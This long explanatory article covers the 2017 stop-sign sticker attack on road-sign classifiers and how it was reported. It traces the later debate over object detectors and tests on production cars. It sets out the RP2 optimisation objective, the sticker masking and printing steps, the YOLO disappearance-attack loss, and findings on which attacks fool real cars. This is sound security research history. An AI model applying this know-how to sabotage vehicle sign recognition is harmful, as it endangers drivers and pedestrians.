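# How the stop-sign sticker attack by Atul Prakash and colleagues was received by the press, museums and teachers

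## What the researchers did to the stop sign and what they said it meant

The stop-sign sticker attack is a computer security experiment from 2017. Researchers at four American universities stuck two black and two white rectangles on an ordinary red stop sign, photographed it, and ran the photographs through a program that labels road signs. The program labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45". A person sees a slightly defaced stop sign. A photograph of the sign became the best-known illustration of attacks on machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

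*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) first described the experiment in July 2017 as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. Its eight authors listed themselves alphabetically. Ivan Evtimov, Earlence Fernandes and Tadayoshi Kohno were at the University of Washington, Kevin Eykholt and Atul Prakash at the University of Michigan, Bo Li and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amir Rahmati at Stony Brook University. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed version, came out a year later at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. It dropped the alphabetical order, listed Eykholt first and Prakash seventh, gave the first two authors equal credit and added a ninth author, Chaowei Xiao. Between the two, the team also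 used the title "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models", so the same work may appear under three titles.

Prakash's CV lists him as a professor at Michigan since 2001 and a visiting scientist at Google from September 2017 to February 2018, just after the preprint appeared. According to *Atul Prakash*, a profile by the Michigan research institute MICDE, the sticker work originated in his group and inspired GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Universities tend to emphasise their own part in such work. The Tech Policy Lab, the Washington centre that Kohno co-directed, lists the Washington authors first in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017).

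The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. The change, here the stickers, is called the perturbation. The model was a classifier, which takes a picture already cropped to a single object and gives it one label from a fixed list. A self-driving car typically also uses an object detector, which finds the sign in a whole street scene. The researchers wanted targeted misclassification, so they chose in advance which wrong label the model should give. Their attack was white-box, meaning that they designed the perturbation with full knowledge of the model's structure and its weights, the numbers set during training.

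### Designing the stickers

Researchers already knew that tiny changes to the pixels of a digital image can make a classifier give the wrong label. Those attacks require the attacker to edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera can only alter the object in front of it, and very faint changes tend to be lost when they are printed and photographed. The digital attacks also alter the background of the picture, which doesn't work on a road because the background changes as the car moves. Another group had just reported that printed perturbations on road signs stopped working once the distance and angle varied.

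Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, was the team's way round these obstacles. The attacker first photographs the sign from many distances and angles and in different light. For the full-size posters that they also tested, Evtimov and colleagues used 34 such photographs, none of which had gone into training or testing the classifier. The algorithm then searches for one pattern that pushes the classifier towards the chosen wrong label across the whole set. In the preprint's notation, slightly simplified, it looks for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

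$$\lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} J\big(f(x_i+M\delta),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The last term, which matters most, adds up J over the k photographs (the x's). J is large when the output of the classifier, f, is far from y*, the label the attacker wants, so the sum is small only if the pattern works on the photographs taken together. The mask M is a grid of ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else, which keeps the perturbation off the background. The first term penalises strong changes, and λ sets how heavily. NPS, the "non-printability score", rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The search needs white-box access to work out how J responds to each small change in the pattern.

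The researchers shaped the mask to look like vandalism. One version spelled out LOVE and HATE on the sign. The other was the set of four rectangles, which they called abstract art. To make the stickers, they printed the whole sign at full size, cut out the areas that carried the perturbation, and used the rest of the print as a stencil to position the pieces. They stressed that the attack takes only a colour printer and a camera. That is true of making the stickers, but the attack also required access to the model. They argued that an attacker without access could usually probe a system and build a similar model from its responses, and that a defender should plan for the strongest attacker anyway. Both are standard arguments in computer security. They did not test the probing method in their experiments.

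### Fifteen positions and a drive

The main target was a small neural network that the researchers trained themselves because they knew of no publicly available classifier for US signs. They called it LISA-CNN, after the LISA collection of American road sign pictures. From the 47 kinds of sign in that collection, they kept the 17 with the most examples, a total of 4,597 pictures, and resized each picture to 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 91% of its test pictures correctly.

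For the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign with a phone from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side, then cropped each picture to the sign and resized it. They counted a position as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the label they had chosen and labelled the clean sign correctly from the same spot. The classifier labelled the clean sign Stop every time, with an average confidence of 96.8%.

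When the sign had the black and white rectangles on it, the classifier labeled it Speed Limit 45 in all 15 positions. The "100%" that later accounts repeat comes from these 15 results on one sign. The researchers noticed that resizing made the stickers too narrow in pictures taken from a sharp angle, so they adjusted the physical stickers by hand to make them wider.

Confidence in the wrong label varied with the viewing position. The classifier divides a total of 1 among its 17 labels and picks the label with the largest share. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, Speed Limit 45 received 0.39 and Stop received 0.30. The scoring rule counts that narrow win the same as the result from 15 feet straight ahead, where the wrong label won by 0.79 to 0.05. In four of the 15 positions, the winning label held less than half of the total. All four were within 10 feet and at an angle, where a car would already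 be nearly level with the sign, so they probably matter less for driving than for a fair reading of the "100%".

The LOVE and HATE stickers did worse, producing Speed Limit 45 in 10 of the 15 positions with an average confidence of 47.9%. The five failures, again all within 10 feet, were classified as Stop four times and Yield once. The most effective perturbation in the preprint was a full-size printed poster of a stop sign with faint changes across its whole surface, which the researchers laid over the real sign. It produced Speed Limit 45 in every position, with an average confidence of about 81%. A similar poster of a Right Turn sign, with changes only to the arrow, fooled the classifier from all 15 positions, though the wrong label was Stop in ten and Added Lane in five.

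A stationary camera at 40 feet is a limited stand-in for a car. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a car at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to stop, so the whole stationary test takes place after such a car should have begun braking. They partly addressed this with a drive-by test, in which they filmed the sign with a phone on a moving car and ran frames from the video through the classifier. The rectangles produced Speed Limit 45 in 84.8% of those frames. They also attacked a second classifier, trained mainly on German road signs, and got the label they wanted in 80% of the stationary pictures and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. This makes it unlikely that the first result was a quirk of one small network. But they again had full access to the model, so the tests do not show that a single set of stickers would fool any classifier.

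The researchers did not test the attack on an automated car. The car in the drive-by test only carried the phone, and it never went faster than 20 mph. The researchers cropped the pictures by hand so that the classifier always received a clear image of one sign, whereas a real vehicle would first need an object detector to find the sign. Evtimov and colleagues wrote that they were testing only the classifier and left object detectors to future work, which some of them had begun by the end of the year. The tests also left out other information a car might use. In its account of the work, Tech Policy Lab listed lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and GPS among the sensors that self-driving systems can carry besides cameras.

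### Two ways of describing the danger

Prakash and his colleagues wrote about risk in two quite different tones, and much of the stop sign's later reception depended on which one people picked up.

Evtimov and colleagues warned in their preprint that if an attacker can make a vision system take a Stop sign for a Speed Limit sign, "that can lead to severe consequences". Eykholt and colleagues kept the phrase in 2018 and tied it to autonomous driving systems. In response to an earlier finding that such attacks fail on real signs, the preprint also made the stronger claim that its result implied "immediate security and safety concerns" wherever neural networks control physical objects such as cars. Evtimov, Eykholt and two other team members went further in a December 2017 blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, where they wrote that misclassified road signs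 could have "potentially catastrophic consequences".

The team also put a list of frequently asked questions on its project website, which was much calmer in tone. There the team wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars", a line quoted in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (Morris, 2017). A news item from UC San Diego, where Kohno had earned his doctorate, quoted another part of the FAQ, in which the team said the work was valuable because it highlighted "potential issues that future self-driving car algorithms might have to address". According to The Drive's *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs*, University of Washington researchers gave further reasons for doubt in August 2017. They pointed out that a car could check a sign against its map and surroundings, since a 65 mph limit makes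 no sense on a city street, and that extra sensors could serve as a backstop.

The two tones are mostly compatible. The sentence about severe consequences describes what would follow if a car's vision system could be fooled in this way, while the FAQ addresses whether the cars of 2017 could be, which the team thought they probably couldn't. Tech Policy Lab combined the two when it said the research was meant to make future technology safer by finding the risks early. The word "immediate" is harder to reconcile with the FAQ. The experiment tested two classifiers the team had trained itself, using hand-cropped pictures. It gave good reason to worry about a kind of model that car makers might well be using, but no direct evidence about any car on the road, so the FAQ describes more accurately what the team had shown. The preprint linked to the FAQ, but anyone who read only the paper would have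 missed the plainest statement of the limits.

The researchers also wrote more boldly in the FAQ than in the preprint about whether people would notice the attack. Because graffiti is common on road signs, they wrote in the FAQ, "it is unlikely that casual observers would suspect that anything is amiss". This is plausible for the stickers, and the whole design depends on it, but the team had not tested it. In the preprint, they made the claim about the faint poster only as a hypothesis and left studies of how people react to such signs for later.

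The warnings and reassurances quoted here from 2017 and 2018 all come from the team as a whole or from members other than Prakash, who was not one of the four who wrote the blog post. When later accounts call the stop sign "his," the view of the danger they attach to it is still the team's.

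## How newspapers and websites reported it in 2017 and 2018

The idea of altering a road sign to fool a machine was in circulation before the stickers were printed. A September 2016 blog post on decomposition.al, *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, described stickers on a sign that would be too subtle for a human driver to notice. In February 2017, five months before the preprint, OpenAI wrote in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* that an attacker could use stickers or paint to make an autonomous vehicle mistake a stop sign for a yield sign or something else. Evtimov and colleagues added test results and photographs, and the photographs were more useful to the press.

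### Who drew on whom

Many of the first reports drew on an article in the motoring magazine Car and Driver. Autoblog quoted an interview from the magazine on 4 August, so the article must have been out by then. The Drive used the same article in a report published by 8 August, as did Digital Trends in *Stickers on street signs can confuse self-driving cars, researchers show* and Samuels (2017) on an IBM blog on 10 August. Engadget published *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* on 6 August, and Inquirer published *Automated cars get confused by vandalized street signs* (2017) the next day. By 11 August the security writer Bruce Schneier had posted *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) on his blog, Schneier on Security. Highways Magazine covered the story for the British road trade.

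Morris covered the experiment for Fortune on 2 September and credited the technology site Ars Technica with highlighting it first, although Autoblog had run the story four weeks earlier. A UC San Diego news item repeated the credit. It also used Morris's phrase "most dramatic example" and his comparison with natural weathering, so the university probably took the claim about Ars Technica from him.

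Other writers also relied on other outlets' reports. Car Throttle, a British motoring site, credited The Telegraph. Grand Tour Nation's *Apparently Self-Driving Cars Can Be Hacked By Stickers* follows Autoblog's report almost point by point, so some of its details are at least two steps removed from the paper.

Outlets copying the story confused who had said what. Car and Driver had interviewed Tarek El-Gaaly, a senior research scientist at Voyage, a self-driving start-up. According to Autoblog, El-Gaaly suggested that a car could check a sign against its location, so that it wouldn't drive at highway speed in a city. He added that several cameras and lidar sensors could provide a backup. Engadget credited the context check to the research team. The Drive credited both remedies to University of Washington researchers, with a very similar example. Since The Drive was working from the same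 Car and Driver article, these reassurances were probably El-Gaaly's and not the team's, though they fit the tone of the team's own FAQ.

Autoblog reported the remedies El-Gaaly discussed, but Samuels, writing for IBM, picked out a different part of the interview, in which El-Gaaly called such attacks a cause for concern and thought they could become easier to imitate.

Several reports also gave incomplete credit for the research. Engadget, The Drive and Digital Trends named only the University of Washington, perhaps because the preprint's alphabetical list put Ivan Evtimov of Washington first. Data Science Central's *Robust Attacks on Machine Learning Models* named only Tadayoshi Kohno. Schneier reprinted the full list of authors, with Prakash sixth of eight.

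### The car that wasn't there

Most outlets wrote that the stickers had fooled a car. Digital Trends reported that the team "managed to confuse a self-driving car", a few paragraphs after mentioning that the work took place in a lab. SC Media wrote that the researchers fooled "vehicles" two-thirds of the time. The Drive wrote that the researchers had examined the programs that cars use to identify objects. TechRadar's *Driverless cars can be tricked with simple stickers on road signs* came closer to the real set-up. It explained that a driverless car has one component that finds objects and another that classifies them, but it still described the stickers as tricking driverless car systems. All of these accounts were wrong because the team trained the classifiers itself and cropped the pictures by hand, and no car ever read the sign.

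Grand Tour Nation assumed that the researchers had used cars and complained that its source never mentioned which ones. It sensibly told readers not to assume a Tesla Model S, but wrongly guessed that the researchers had built a "car" of their own.

Other outlets were less careful. My TechDecisions' *Who Got Hacked This Week?*, a slideshow dated 11 August, stated that the researchers "did not reveal the manufacturers tested", but they had tested research classifiers, not any manufacturer's system. It also wrongly said that the team placed stickers "on cars", and warned that "most" autonomous cars would misread the signs. The team had no data on what share of cars the attack might affect. Digital Trends also put "most" in quotation marks and attributed the point to Car and Driver, so the word probably came from that magazine.

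Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* said that the researchers had hacked into an "unnamed" manufacturer's driving software before the test. In fact, no manufacturer was involved, and the researchers had built the network themselves. Several reports correctly explained that an attacker would need to know how the car's software classified signs (the white-box assumption), and Car Throttle may have taken this to mean that the researchers had already broken into the software.

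A post on Data Science Central said that Kohno had fooled "typical AI software, such as built into a Tesla S", and that tricking Tesla drivers was likely to become a sport. The tests provided no evidence about the systems in Tesla's cars.

The paper's abstract may have contributed to the confusion. In the 2017 version, which Schneier and Data Science Central both reprinted, the team wrote of "real road sign recognition" and of success in "100% of the testing conditions", but didn't mention that they had trained the classifier. Someone who read only the abstract could easily have thought the team had attacked a car's own system. Eykholt and colleagues were a little clearer in the 2018 abstract, where they specified "standard-architecture road sign classifiers" and reported the laboratory results separately from those for the video frames.

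Some reporters got this right in 2017. Morris told Fortune's readers that the researchers had trained their own AI on a library of sign images and had not used any commercial self-driving or vision system. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) also made clear that the classifier was the team's own. It reported that the training set contained about 4,500 signs and said that the classifiers in real cars would probably be harder to fool.

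IEEE Spectrum also wrongly described "white box" access as the ability to feed pictures into the model and see what comes out, as the owner of a self-driving car might do. That is black-box access, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, and the team had not tried a black-box attack. The article therefore made it sound as if anyone who owned the car could carry out the demonstrated attack, which the experiment did not show.

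### Numbers, signs and pictures

The press reported the percentages more accurately. Autoblog described all four attacks and got the counts right. Most reports gave the LOVE and HATE stickers a success rate of two-thirds, while IEEE Spectrum gave 73.33%. Both figures are correct, because the higher one also counts the position where the network classified the sign as Yield. Morris, who was careful elsewhere, wrote that the four rectangles worked slightly less consistently than the full-size poster, but both worked in all 15 positions.

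Reports were less accurate about the details of the signs. Uproxx reported that the stickers made a right turn sign look like a left turn sign, but the network had classified it as Stop or Added Lane. Pascu (2017), in *Self-driving cars can be hacked with some stickers and a printer*, listed Speed Limit and Yield among the signs tested. The preprint described attacks on Stop and Right Turn signs, and Speed Limit and Yield were among the network's incorrect classifications. Global News' *Here's how scientists convinced self-driving cars* described the rectangles as stencilled paint made to resemble tape. They were printed stickers, and the team had used a stencil only to position them.

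Slashdot's *You Can Trick Self-Driving Cars By Defacing Street Signs*, which quoted the security news site Bleeping Computer on 8 August, mistakenly treated the poster as an entirely new sign that would trick human observers too. The poster still showed a stop sign, and the team expected people to read it as one.

Picture editors often preferred the LOVE and HATE sign, probably because its words look more like ordinary street graffiti than the rectangles do. Engadget ran it, and Inquirer and Car Throttle focused their accounts on it. But it was the weaker of the two sticker attacks, so a reader who saw that sign and then read "100 percent" would have matched the best result with the wrong picture. Global News avoided this problem by showing the poster and the rectangles, the two versions that had worked every time.

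### What readers and other critics said

Schneier on Security reported that the stickers could cause "a car to think" a stop sign was a 45 mph sign. Several of the 47 comments were more exact than the post. One commenter, Sean Colbath, called the post's title "completely misleading" and suggested "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built" instead.

That title would have been accurate. Colbath was harsher about the science. He wrote that the classifier was only about 90% accurate and that speed limit signs made up a quarter of its training data, so any misread sign was likely to be classified as a speed limit. Another commenter, Jeremy, suspected a bias towards seeing 45 mph signs everywhere. The uneven training set may well have made Speed Limit 45 an easier target, but it can't explain the whole result. The same network classified the clean stop sign correctly,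 and when it misread the Right Turn sign, it did not choose a speed limit.

Other readers doubted that anyone would bother. Harald K. pointed out that an attacker needs knowledge of the model and a lot of computing power, whereas anyone can swap two road signs by hand or drop things from a bridge. Another commenter, JF, cited a 1997 Washington Post report about three friends who stole road signs during a night of drinking in 1996. Soon afterwards, three teenagers died when their car went through an intersection where the stop sign was missing. On the Boing Boing forum, under the headline *"Adversarial perturbations" reliably trick AIs about what kind of road-sign they're seeing*, a reader likewise noted that vandals can alter signs to fool people too.

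According to SlashGear's *Confusing Autonomous Cars Might Be Worryingly Easy*, the researchers accepted that removing signs causes mayhem but argued that people quickly spot and fix it, while a subtle change could go on misleading machines. The argument is reasonable, but JF's example shows that people may not fix the problem quickly enough. Simple sabotage therefore remains a serious alternative to the sticker attack, although stickers might stay in place unnoticed.

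Schneier's readers also compared El-Gaaly's remedy with their own experience. Ollie Jones, who drove a Tesla, said that ice covered a 45 mph sign on his commute one morning, but the dashboard still changed to the right limit, apparently because the car had stored the sign's location. Jim A. pointed out that maps don't show the hand-held signs used at roadworks, with "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. Trusting the map over the camera would therefore protect a car well from stickers on permanent signs but poorly at roadworks.

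### From car news to the weakness of AI

In the summer of 2017, the press covered the attack as a story about cars, and it continued to do so for a while. In November, the Detroit News report *Carmakers Grapple With Robot-Car Hacking Fears* (Laing, 2017) included how cars read traffic signs among the worries facing developers who were hurrying to get self-driving cars on the road.

By December writers were mentioning the stop sign in passing to explain other research. That month Slashdot quoted a news story about MIT researchers who had fooled Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service. Confusing a panda with a gibbon, the standard textbook example, seems harmless, so the writer used a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign to show why the finding mattered.

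In February 2018, the Indian newspaper Business Standard carried *What if self-driving cars can't see stop signs?*, a Bloomberg opinion piece by Buchanan. Despite the headline, the text gives the stop sign only one sentence. The piece is about what Buchanan called AI's "embarrassing secret", that it is easy to fool. His other examples included a tabby cat that an algorithm classified as guacamole and a clip of Verdi's Requiem altered so that Google's speech recognition interpreted it as a command to open a website. He also reported that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley had tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found a way around all of them.

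Buchanan wrote of "indistinguishable" changes to the sign, but anybody can see the stickers. He also said the sign could be misread as "Speed Limit 80", whereas the main experiment produced 45. The 80 may come from the team's second classifier, which was trained mainly on German signs. Neither difference weakens his argument much, because he was describing something that could happen, not a test result. His broader claim rested on attacks against several kinds of system, which support it better than the stop sign alone could have.

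By then the press was also using other objects as examples of such attacks. In July 2018 Matthew Hutson reported for Science from the International Conference on Machine Learning. MIT News's summary of his article mentioned a 3D-printed turtle that an AI system took for a rifle, and Aleksander Madry's view that researchers need to "rethink all of our machine learning pipeline". The Daily Dot used the stop sign in a general story about neural networks' mistakes and credited the photograph to Kevin Eykholt of Michigan. It reported that the additions made stop signs "unrecognizable" to the algorithms in self-driving cars. In fact the network recognised a sign every time, but the wrong one, which is more dangerous because a system that finds no match can at least slow down.

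### A laboratory result in a database of harms

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI that opened in November 2020, also includes IEEE Spectrum's article on the stop sign in full, as Report 2294. The report is not attached to any incident because of how the editors came to divide their material.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) defined an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Two years of reports that did not meet this definition had accumulated in the review queue. The editors thought these reports still helped people see where AI might do harm, so they proposed a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They borrowed the division from computer security, where specialists list a known flaw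 in web server software separately from any leak of private data.

McGregor and colleagues announced the change on the database's blog in December 2022. Their three examples were the stop sign, a Chinese AI "prosecutor" and the risks of deepfakes in online relationships. They did not count the stop sign as an incident because, they wrote, "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited." The picture was again the LOVE and HATE sign, under IEEE Spectrum's headline that such changes can "completely fool" machine learning.

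The editors applied the same rule to a study of Tesla's Autopilot by security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. One report on the study described small stickers on the road that could make the car steer into the wrong lane. The AI Incident Database (2022) had listed this as an incident, then moved it to the issues because the reports contained "projected harms" and no harm in the real world. Autopilot was already in use on the road, whereas the stop-sign experiment tested a network that existed only for research, so the experiment plainly could not qualify as an incident either.

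Even "issue" fits the stop-sign attack only loosely. McGregor and colleagues describe issues as notices that an incident is likely unless the people who deploy AI systems act to prevent it. The comparison with computer security also assumes a flaw in software that people use, and the team had not claimed in its FAQ to have found one. The entry makes more sense as a record of a type of weakness that car makers should check for than as a warning about a particular product.

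The database also includes a report that repeats the older misunderstanding. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) describes the experiment as a study by Dawn Song of Berkeley that used stickers to trick "a self-driving car".

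## Whether the stickers would fool a real car

Earlier in the month that the sticker preprint appeared, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues, all at the University of Illinois, had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that altered signs were unlikely to cause problems for a moving car. They reasoned that a perturbation tends to work only from a narrow range of distances, while a car sees a sign from many distances as it approaches. If the car took a running majority vote over its video frames, a few misread frames wouldn't matter.

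They tested this on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used object detector, with altered stop signs printed on office paper. One of their three methods clearly showed the effect of distance. From half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones. From 1.5 metres it found 27% and 28%, so the alterations no longer made a difference. One attack on a classifier, however, worked better from the greater distance, and they thought this was probably because its pattern was coarser. They also drove a Lincoln with a camera on the windscreen towards larger prints fixed to a real stop sign. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames but otherwise treated the altered and unaltered prints much the same.

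The weakness in Lu and colleagues' argument is that they used methods designed to alter a single digital image. Patterns made that way may fail at other distances even if a pattern designed for many distances would work. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". Prakash and his colleagues had designed RP2 to make such patterns, and they answered the objection about distance and angle, at least for a classifier, with their tests from 15 positions and their drive-by test.

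### Trying the stickers on object detectors

In October the Illinois group raised a different objection. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found the stop sign in every picture from the preprint, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. In full-resolution videos that Prakash's team supplied on request, Faster R-CNN detected even small, distant signs. The critics thought the effect too strong to need a significance test, so they posted the processed videos instead of publishing detection rates. The dispute was friendly, and the critics thanked all eight preprint authors for sharing data and commenting on the manuscript.

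Lu and colleagues wrote that an attack on a road sign classifier poses "no particular threat", because nobody uses such a classifier without a detector to find the sign first. They considered the hand-cropping in the original experiment a poor substitute for that step. A close crop, resized to a standard square, makes near and distant signs look much the same, so the experiment tested the stickers under less variation than the 15 positions suggest. A detector draws its boxes loosely, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place each time. It also uses the sign's surroundings, and YOLO works from more pixels than the 32-by-32 pictures the classifier received.

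The argument about cropping is good but a little overstated, because pictures from sharp angles still distorted the stickers and the team had to widen them by hand. The test is harder to interpret because the team had designed the stickers to fool its own classifier, not YOLO. The stickers' failure might mean that detectors are hard to fool, or only that stickers designed for one model don't work on another. The critics claimed only that nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled.

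That changed within two months, and three of the four critics were the first to fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed patterns from videos taken while approaching stop signs, then printed three of them and stuck them over a real sign. Only the most extreme pattern worked at all well. With trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter print of that pattern in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for a clean sign. The comparison was less useful against the sky, because the detector often missed clean signs too. Small stickers worked only occasionally. Lu and colleagues concluded that fooling a detector takes large changes and that the box-finding step acts as a kind of natural defence.

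### New stickers that hid the sign

Prakash's team replied the same month with stickers designed for YOLO, two coloured rectangles across the top and bottom of the sign. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described a short video in which YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake. The note gave no success rates. Four of the authors also included the attack on YOLO in the blog post they published on 30 December.

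The full account came in a workshop paper, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The goal had changed from a wrong label to no detection at all, which the authors called a disappearance attack. YOLO v2 divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, so there are 1,805 chances to find the sign. The team therefore replaced the part of RP2 that measures distance from the attacker's chosen label with

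$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,\,b}\;P(s,b,\text{stop sign}\mid x)$$

Here x is the scene, s is a grid cell and b is one of the cell's boxes. J is the highest probability of a stop sign in any box, and the algorithm lowers J until it is below YOLO's detection threshold.

Early versions of the attack failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so Eykholt and colleagues placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the search. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because blotchy patterns lost their effect at a distance.

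The researchers filmed the sign from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view, then counted the frames in which the detector failed to detect a stop sign. The Faster R-CNN figures measure transfer, or how well a pattern designed against one model works on another.

| Detector and setting | Full-size poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
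| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The abstract gives transfer rates only for the poster. The stickers did much worse, and outdoors they hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one frame in five.

Even so, the reply settled the main dispute by showing that stickers can hide a stop sign from a standard object detector in most frames, both indoors and outdoors, if the attacker knows the detector. A car that took a majority vote over the frames would then still miss the sign. The figures would be more convincing alongside the miss rate for a clean sign filmed the same way, because the Illinois group had found that YOLO misses many ordinary stop signs at a distance.

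The reply did not change the 2017 result. Eykholt and colleagues did not make a detector detect the stop sign but misclassify it, though they listed that as a possible future attack. They did not film from a moving vehicle this time, and they called the effect on a car's full control system "an important open question".

Another group had meanwhile attacked a system with both a detector and a classifier. *Rogue Signs*, a paper from January 2018, describes a drive at about 10 mph towards a printed, altered traffic sign, with a camera behind the windscreen. A simple detector located signs by their shape and passed them to a neural network classifier. The paper reports that the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 95.74% of the frames in which the detector found the sign. An attack on a classifier can therefore matter even when a detector comes first, so "no particular threat" is too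 sweeping, although the researchers were again using their own test system.

### Simpler ways to sabotage a sign

Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction could just knock the stop sign over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised this objection to a large body of work on defending models from very small perturbations. They found that researchers often justified this work by citing the stop-sign attack, although its stickers were "far from subtle". Covering the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign takes less effort and expertise, needs no knowledge of the model, and works from every angle. They added that signs also blow down in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars already have to make the cars safe at junctions where the sign is missing.

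Prakash's team gave the best answer in 2017, which is that people soon replace a missing sign but may leave a subtly altered one in place. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may last longer, and add that it may be easier to deny.

I find no equally good answer to the point about missing signs.

A car that can safely handle a missing stop sign, for instance by checking a map, should also handle one that stickers have hidden from it. That ability would help less against an attack that makes a car detect a sign that is not there.

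### Tests on cars on sale

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported the first successful attack on the sign-reading system of a production car, which they did not name. They worked in Harman International's automotive security unit. Because they couldn't see inside the car's software, they designed altered speed limit signs to fool their own classifiers. They displayed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, filmed them with a camera, and shortlisted those that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the viewing positions. Then they printed a hand-picked few and drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

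Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those worked on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed a severe selection, so the figure is weak evidence of how often altered signs would work in general. It also includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues had not expected but counted as a success. They used speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no others. Stickers on a stop sign would have had no effect on the sign display of such a car, because it did not recognise stop signs.

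Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large-scale measurement in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they revealed only that the four were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both.

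The team recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the stickers from the 2018 workshop paper, and designed each against two different detectors. They tested these on five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 combinations, and drove three runs of each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Twenty-eight combinations never worked, and the other two worked every time. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used the stickers recreated from the work of Prakash's team.

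Such stickers can fool a car on sale, but they worked for only one sign on one car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar research models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

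### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars stored any sign they had detected until they passed its position. In one test they showed a car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, and the car still displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work for the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after one brief detection, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

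Suppose a car takes m short stretches of road to reach a sign, each long enough for the system to store what it detects, and an attack works in each stretch with probability x. Then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m$$

If each attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the false sign about 97%. When the team applied a fuller version of this calculation to the recreated stickers, the stickers' success rate against YOLO v2 fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches. The stickers worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

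The calculation probably underestimates how often the attack would succeed. It counts a stop sign detected at the last moment as a failed attack, although by then the car may be too close to stop. Memory also can't account for all the failed attacks on the car park roof. One of the two cars that recognised stop signs had no such memory, yet every attack on it failed, and the car that the stickers fooled did have it.

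Wang and colleagues also did not try to make a car mistake one sign for another, the error that made the 2017 sign famous. They pointed out that the result would depend on whether a car replaces its stored reading with a later one, which nobody outside the manufacturers knew.

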